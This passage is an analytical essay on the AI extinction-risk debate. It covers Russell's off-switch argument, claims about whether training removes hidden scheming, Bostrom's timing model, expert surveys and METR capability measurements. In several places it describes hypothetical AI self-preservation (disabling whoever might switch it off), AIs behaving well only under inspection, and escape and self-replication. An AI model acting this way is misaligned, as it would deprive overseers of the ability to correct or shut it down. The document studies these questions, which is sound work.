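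When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with an example of instrumental convergence. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee disables anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without any safeguards.

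Russell and LeCun both have a point. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and it has a 5% chance of being switched off on the way. Disabling the person who might switch it off then gains the robot 0.05, so any penalty above 0.05 for disabling people will deter it. But the penalty works only if it covers everything the robot could do to the same effect, such as persuading the person to go home early. Russell's example shows that ambition can come from planning as well as from evolution. LeCun's reply shifts the dispute from the nature of intelligence to whether engineers are competent enough to design such a penalty.

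Competition between AI systems might also act as a form of evolution, because companies copy and extend the models that do well and drop the others. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that this selection will favour selfish AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree, comparing the process to domestication because people do the selecting and usually want docile, obedient systems. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* likewise treats an AI that refuses to be switched off as a science-fiction nightmare. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that escaped and reproduced without supervision could become very dangerous. Their comparison is therefore reassuring only if people keep control of the selection, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

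### Jet engines and first flights

According to the Korean outlet iNews24, LeCun said at the same event in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He often compares AI with aviation. Early aircraft were dangerous, and nobody proved in advance that a jet could carry people safely across an ocean. Engineers made jets safe by building them, studying the faults and improving the design.

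The comparison supports his optimism about engineers, but it also suggests the standard reply, which is that a failed superintelligence might leave no one alive to investigate. As Soares puts it in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, "you die if you get it wrong". When aircraft failed, humanity survived and could go on building them. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank, simulated thousands of flights by raising and lowering the pressure, and found that the metal had cracked from fatigue. Later aircraft were safer because of what they learned.

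LeCun answers that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and dominate humanity. If he is right, AI's equivalents of the Comet crashes will involve weak systems and teach developers what they need to know. He attributes the Hugging Face attack to a failure of human oversight and badly designed test environments. Aviation offers some support for his view, since manufacturers test engines on the ground and use test pilots before the aircraft carry passengers.

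But an AI that understands its situation might behave better when it is being inspected, which a cracked fuselage can't do. Engineers in 1954 also had a good theory of metals under stress, so they could work out why the Comet failed once they knew where to look. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks. Airlines follow "proper safety standards" because regulators can ground their planes, while AI companies still write many of their own standards.

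### Can training shape an AI's values directly?

While LeCun trusts a design that doesn't fully exist yet, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that the methods developers already use give them a great deal of control. Their 2023 essay "AI Is Easy to Control" put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critique by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

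Belrose and Pope argue that developers have far more control over an AI than a parent or an employer has over a person. Developers can adjust an AI's neurons, run the same conversation a thousand times with small changes, and restore yesterday's copy if today's lesson goes badly. Parents and employers can influence a person only from outside, with praise, punishment and persuasion, yet people still manage to raise mostly decent children. Belrose and Pope also expect AIs to learn human values early, because text written by people is full of moral judgements and even young children understand the basics. They therefore expect an AI to have a fairly good grasp of right and wrong long before it could take over.

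They call AIs "white boxes", meaning that the training process has access to everything inside them. Soares objected that having an AI's parameters is far from understanding them. He also feared that as companies came to understand AI better, they would learn how to make it more capable before they learned how to make it safe. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because gradient descent adjusts the parts of the network that contribute to bad behaviour even if the person running it has no idea how the network works.

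This also gives them an answer to the fear that an AI might behave well in training while secretly planning to rebel. A secret plan takes up parts of the network that could be doing something useful, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose those parts.

How far this is true depends on the details of training. At each step, gradient descent changes a parameter *w* in proportion to ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the training error *L* changes when *w* does. Suppose that *w* affects only what the AI does when it has a real chance to seize power, and that training never includes such a chance. Changing *w* then makes no difference to *L*, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent leaves *w* alone. Developers often add "weight decay", which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it shrinks *w* by one part in 100,000, then after 500,000 steps *w* has fallen to

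(1 − 0.00001)^500,000 ≈ 0.7%

of its original size. So machinery that serves only a secret plan would tend to fade away, as Belrose and Pope expect. But a scheming AI may not need separate machinery. It could plot with the same general ability to plan that it uses for its ordinary work, and training would keep strengthening that ability.

Byrnes adds that people can keep a desire secret for years without their brains overwriting it. He expects the most dangerous AI to work more like a brain than like a language model, so he doubts that evidence from language models will apply to it. Belrose says that the argument does not depend on language models and applies wherever developers use white-box optimisation to align a system. She may be right, but the argument is much better supported for systems that people have trained and tested than for designs that nobody has built.

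Belrose and Pope also reject the comparison between AI training and human evolution, on which Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily. Natural selection shaped human values only indirectly, by selecting genomes that built brains, which then learned from decades of experience, guided by crude inborn rewards such as the taste of sugar. They argue that training an AI is more like that lifetime of learning, which often produces the values that parents and teachers intend. Evolution also couldn't make our ancestors desire genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has read many descriptions of what people want. And evolution could respond to the invention of contraception only over many generations, while a developer who noticed a similar problem in a model could retrain it within weeks.

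These are strong objections to using evolution to forecast how AI will turn out. But selecting for one thing can still produce a desire for another, and ordinary upbringing sometimes goes badly wrong too. Retraining also helps only if the developer notices the problem while the AI is still too weak to resist. Still, anyone who thinks misalignment is nearly certain needs to argue from how training works rather than from human evolution.

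### Years of life lost by waiting

Even a very controllable superintelligence carries some risk, so optimists also need a reason to build it. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of the technology, offers one in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which a superintelligence might be able to treat by curing ageing and disease. In a passage quoted in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

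Suppose a person can expect to live another *L*₀ years without superintelligence and *L*₁ years if it goes well, and that with probability *p* it kills everyone at once. Building it gives the person a longer life on average if

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

For someone with 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds, the break-even *p* is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they stopped ageing but still had a 0.07% risk each year of dying from other causes, such as accidents (1/0.0007 is about 1,400). Healthy young adults in rich countries already have a yearly risk of death roughly that low.

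So a person who cared only about the length of their own life could agree with MIRI that the risk is above 90% and still want superintelligence built tomorrow. The break-even risk stays high even under quite pessimistic assumptions about the benefits. If a friendly superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing, and people otherwise lived as long as they would have anyway, the average life after success would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. It falls a long way only if the gain is modest in every case. If success added just 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

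### The option of waiting

The 97% figure assumes a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. But people could also build it later, when they know more about how to make it safe. Waiting has a cost, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Suppose that the risk is 20% today. Building at once gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Waiting a year gives them that year plus a 99.25% chance of being alive to take the gamble at a new risk *p*′, so waiting is better if

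1 + 0.9925 × 1,400 × (1 − *p*′) > 1,120.

A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk, *p*′, to below about 19.5%, a drop of just over half a percentage point. Someone who should accept a 97% risk rather than never have superintelligence should also wait years for a fairly small improvement in safety.

How long to wait depends heavily on age. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year should wait only if the delay lowers the risk by almost nine percentage points. A healthy ten-year-old is so unlikely to die in the next year that waiting is worthwhile even if it does nothing for safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom, is in between. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries about his own chances of reaching 65. His opposition is consistent even with purely selfish reasoning,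 because a man of his age in Sweden has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year and should prefer to wait if that would cut a 20% risk by a third of a percentage point.

Bostrom's models account for the progress in safety that waiting would allow, and under many assumptions they favour developing superintelligence quickly and pausing, if at all, near the end. This timing makes sense if researchers learn most about controlling a powerful system once they have one to study, because the risk then falls fastest just before launch. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause near the end would be hard to get right, because it would come when the system was most valuable and the company that owned it was most afraid of being overtaken.

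Some versions of Bostrom's model give extra weight to the worst off, which shortens the wait further because the old and the sick have the least time left. This is a humane consideration that people who call for a pause often overlook. But anyone who applies this weighting has to decide how much extra risk the young should bear to help the old and the sick.

### Risk aversion and future generations

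The calculation also treats the thousandth year of life as worth just as much as the next one. Many people would not trade a sure 40 years for a small chance of 1,400. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the break-even risk falls from 97% to

1 − √(40/1,400) ≈ 83%.

Bostrom uses curves of this general kind and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

Diminishing returns matter much more if superintelligence makes people richer than if it makes them live longer. In "The A.I. Dilemma," the economist Charles Jones finds that the acceptable risk depends greatly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. If even unlimited wealth could make a year of life only one-sixth better, raising its value from, say, 6 to 7, then no amount of economic growth could justify a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Jones also finds that people should accept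 far more risk if AI reduces mortality, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more of them.

Most of the case for speed disappears once future generations count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist matter. According to the paper's forum version, he had also planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal view, which includes everyone who might ever live, but left this out for length. In 2003 he had argued that, for a utilitarian who takes the impersonal view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation might last a billion years, one more percentage point of survival probability is worth ten million years on average, so a decade's delay is trivial.

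Even on this view, waiting is risky, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered disease and other dangers together have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and that a friendly superintelligence would prevent them. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. The average person alive today should demand a reduction more than six times as large.

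Bostrom says in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he doesn't necessarily endorse it all things considered. He adds that wanting one's children to have happy lives favours a longer wait, while wanting the same for one's parents favours a shorter one. He defends analysing the narrower view on the grounds that governments and voters rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but most people don't decide public questions by maximising their own life expectancy either. They would generally think it wrong to risk the lives of eight billion people who hadn't agreed to it, however good the odds looked.

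A selfish developer could make safety research counterproductive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Suppose that society should accept at most 3%, but a company will launch superintelligence at anything below 20%. While the risk is 30%, the company waits. If a new safety technique lowers the risk to 19%, the company launches, and everyone is exposed to a danger they would otherwise have avoided, at least for now. So we can't decide when to build superintelligence from the argument from benefits alone, because we also need to know whose benefits count and who decides.

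### AI as humanity's successor

A small minority would accept superintelligence even if it replaced us. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of fearing it. On this view, what matters is that intelligence continues and spreads, whether or not our descendants are biological. Critics say this is still human extinction, and that calling the machines our children does nothing for the people who die. Parents also usually choose to have children and live alongside them, whereas most people have not agreed to be succeeded by anything. Nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious, and if they weren't, the universe might be full of intelligence that can't enjoy anything.

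## Why informed people still disagree

LeCun has put his p(doom) below 1%. Soares told Sigal Samuel of Vox that the chance a superintelligence would kill everyone is "above 95 percent" (*The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, 2025). Each has known the other side's arguments for years. Researchers have studied disagreements like this by surveying large numbers of experts and by getting small groups with opposite views to argue for weeks.

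### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at the top AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% responded. It analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

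In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability of AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The typical researcher who responded therefore belongs to the concerned middle.

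Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their minds. The mean rose by only about two points. The question also has no time span and combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Soares's or Hubinger's.

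Wording makes a large difference to survey answers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one randomly chosen group answered the question above, while another estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second group's median was 10%, twice the first group's, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Many respondents probably hadn't thought much about either question before the survey.

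The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics drop out for this reason, the results overstate concern. The invitations gave few clues about the survey's content, and Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate its methods because of misunderstandings. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

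An extreme case shows how much selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer to a close variant of the extinction question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The variant asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which may explain part of the difference, but the attendees had also chosen to come to an event about extinction, so they were not a random sample.

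Other surveys can seem to contradict these numbers because they ask different questions. Portfolio reports that when more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. A person can put that risk at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts questioned in three rounds in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That sounds far more alarming, but the study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and $100 billion is only a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

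### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that might explain why one researcher puts P(doom) at 1% and another at 50%. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference. The 111 who responded, about two-thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

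The answers formed two loose clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

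Field also asked how well people knew four AI safety concepts. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (In his abstract, Field misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew less tended to worry less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

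Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

Even that 5% might not come from learning the arguments. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers have to know the vocabulary for their work. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, and his averages for them are consistent with a group of just seven people. They disagreed so strongly with the claim that the risks are overstated that, by a rough calculation from his averages, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with believing it.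 Suppose that being a safety researcher is equally strongly correlated with knowing the term. Then occupation alone would produce a correlation of

−0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16

between knowing the term and believing the claim, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion within any occupation. That is about two-thirds of what Field found.

He did run a small experiment that bears on whether knowledge makes people worry. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had an effect. The experiment can't rule out that knowledge makes people worry, because one short reading teaches much less than years of study and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

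### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, tested the effect of much longer exposure to opposing views. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which 80 "superforecasters", people who had been excellent at predicting world events, and 89 experts estimated various dangers to humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. Months of discussion had not resolved the groups' disagreement, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject.

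The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in which eleven "concerned" participants and eleven sceptics read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The concerned participants were all domain experts. They were recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

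Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than most people do, as extinction or a near-permanent collapse in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was tiny. A large population permanently controlled by machines would not count. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

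Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the sceptics had not simply misunderstood. This is better evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation than anything in Field's survey, at least for people who have engaged with the subject. But the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled opinions might have changed their views more.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. For each candidate question, they estimated the chance *q* that the answer would be yes and their probability of catastrophe after each answer. A consistent forecaster's present probability *p* must then satisfy

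*p* = *q* × *p*(yes) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(no).

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 3% and would keep that estimate whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured a hundred people. For this person, the question about cyberattacks is useless as a crux.

One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong also questioned the criteria, asking whether the AI would have to break into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder than the other tasks on the list.

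Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they may be. If an event raised a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 2%, the estimate would be more than sixteen times as high, but the gap would shrink only from about 20 points to 18. Changes in the gap therefore mostly reflect whether the concerned group becomes less worried.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about questions of alignment and progress in alignment research. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, would have changed few minds in either group.

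The two groups were much closer on a broader question: whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. But the agreement is partly due to the question's much looser definition of catastrophe.

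### Do sceptics simply expect slower progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel suggests that good forecasters can be less worried than AI safety specialists without expecting AI to stall. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Superforecasters also put AGI slightly earlier, at 2047 compared with the experts' 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100. This panel is a different and broader group than the one that argued in 2023.

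In the 2023 project, too, both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. Assuming only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, the chance that it would do so by 2100, if built, was about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to far surpass people at everything. That difference still matters, because an AI that outperforms people at most work is not yet a superintelligence. But the groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

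Experts also disagree about capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. But mathematicians can check a proof, and everyone who guessed wrong can then revise their forecast, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way.

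### Comparison classes and burdens of proof

Superintelligence has no track record, so people compare it with cases they know. Many sceptics in the 2023 project started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so if we knew nothing else, we might put its chance of dying out in the next century at around 100/300,000, or 0.03%. The concerned participants thought instead of what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Most large mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after humans got there.

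Both comparisons are reasonable, but they give very different answers. The first covers only centuries when nothing was smarter than people. The second leaves out that we are trying to design superintelligent AI, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like. Large mammals also fared much better in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans, so the second comparison is less grim if AI improves gradually. Choosing between the comparisons requires deciding how fast AI will improve and how much control developers will have, which the two sides already disagree about.

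Starting estimates matter because moderate evidence can't overcome a large difference between them. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely in the first world, would be enough. One alarming experiment won't be, so a sceptic who barely reacts to it may be reasoning well.

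The groups also differed in what they accepted as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted demonstrations. Requiring demonstrations protects people from persuasive but wrong arguments, but it works badly if the first clear demonstration of the danger is a catastrophe people can't recover from.

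People sometimes describe this as a dispute over the burden of proof. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, so it can explain why people with similar estimates of the risk disagree about policy, but it gives nobody a reason to lower a probability from 20% to 0.1%. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as a new drug will want companies to prove it safe, as drug companies must. Someone who thinks of a ban as a punishment will want proof of danger, as a court requires proof of guilt. They could agree that the risk is 5% and still want opposite laws. Researchers were divided over the pace of AI in the AI Impacts survey of 2024, where 34% preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower, and 29% liked the current pace.

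### Rabbit or duck

Samuel thinks the two sides hold different worldviews. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compares reading the two sides to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never both at once. She found Yudkowsky and Soares alarmingly compelling until she turned to people who regard AI as a normal technology and found them compelling too. She describes a worldview as a combination of basic assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions, and values. Because these parts support each other, a reader can miss a faulty one.

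This explanation fits the 2023 project, in which weeks of argument changed very little. It fits most AI researchers less well. In a 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so they seem able to hold both views in mind at once. Field's clusters don't show that people are trapped in a worldview either, because anyone who thinks AIs will have no goals of their own has a good reason to think we can switch them off. Samuel's explanation applies equally to both sides, so it gives no reason to doubt the doomers in particular, despite the article's title.

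In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it's hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, and hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of "AI 2027". Yet in November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote that scenario. Both sides agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment remains unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also want independent audits of AI companies, and want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

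Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be a normal technology until something they call strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They disagree about whether that is likely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, and think superintelligence could follow within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. Their worldviews may explain why each side finds its own forecast natural, but people can measure whether automated research speeds up AI progress, and the result should matter to both sides.

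## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says on the disputed points

METR and OpenAI both published measurements of that kind in November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research, while OpenAI found that its own progress had sped up only a little. There is also recent evidence about how capable AI already is, whether developers control what it pursues, and whether people correct their mistakes in time.

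### How capable AI has become

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them too, so that it knows how long each task takes a person. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. On this curve, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

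The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The steepness *b* shows how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against common misreadings. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an agent works for eight hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean the agent can replace an employee for a day, because the tasks are self-contained and the people METR timed knew no more about them than a new hire would.

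Horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's abilities ended, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, growing from 5 to 66 hours takes about fifteen months, so the uncertainty in this one measurement covers more than a year of progress. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

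The statistician William Fithian found a different problem with the chart. METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looks on the chart. It does little to discredit the recent growth, because METR's assumption holds fairly well for longer tasks.

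Other benchmarks have lasted only months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, and the best AI scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

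Sceptics mostly accept these scores but doubt that they measure what matters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 article for Transformer, objects that a computer scores every task, that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. METR concedes that its tasks are unrealistic. On 20 November it published results on longer, more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse when a task called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

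Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap between these horizons and the forecasts grows every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a self-report of 18 November, allows a rough check. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks without help, for two groups of tasks of different lengths. Two estimates are just enough to fit METR's curve if we assume typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve.

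| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart, though it started out far shorter. The 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the data, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Still, the calculation shows how one person can see rapid progress in the same data where another sees an assistant that still needs constant checking.

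The record of past forecasts doesn't clearly favour either side. Pinker and Marcus expected language models to keep making certain mistakes, but the models soon stopped making them. Naam thinks the AI 2027 forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate" but badly overestimated what agents can do at work. To settle the question, someone would have to give agents real projects that take people months, and let the people who need the work judge the results. If agents succeeded at four out of five, Naam's objection would fail. If METR's chart showed task horizons of months while agents still needed help with an afternoon's work, it would be a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive.

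### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share also doesn't translate directly into faster research, because Claude might be leading parts of the work that weren't slowing progress.

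In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in a private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version would have had a more reassuring picture than Anthropic did.

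METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

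METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also said the doubling might be an overestimate, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

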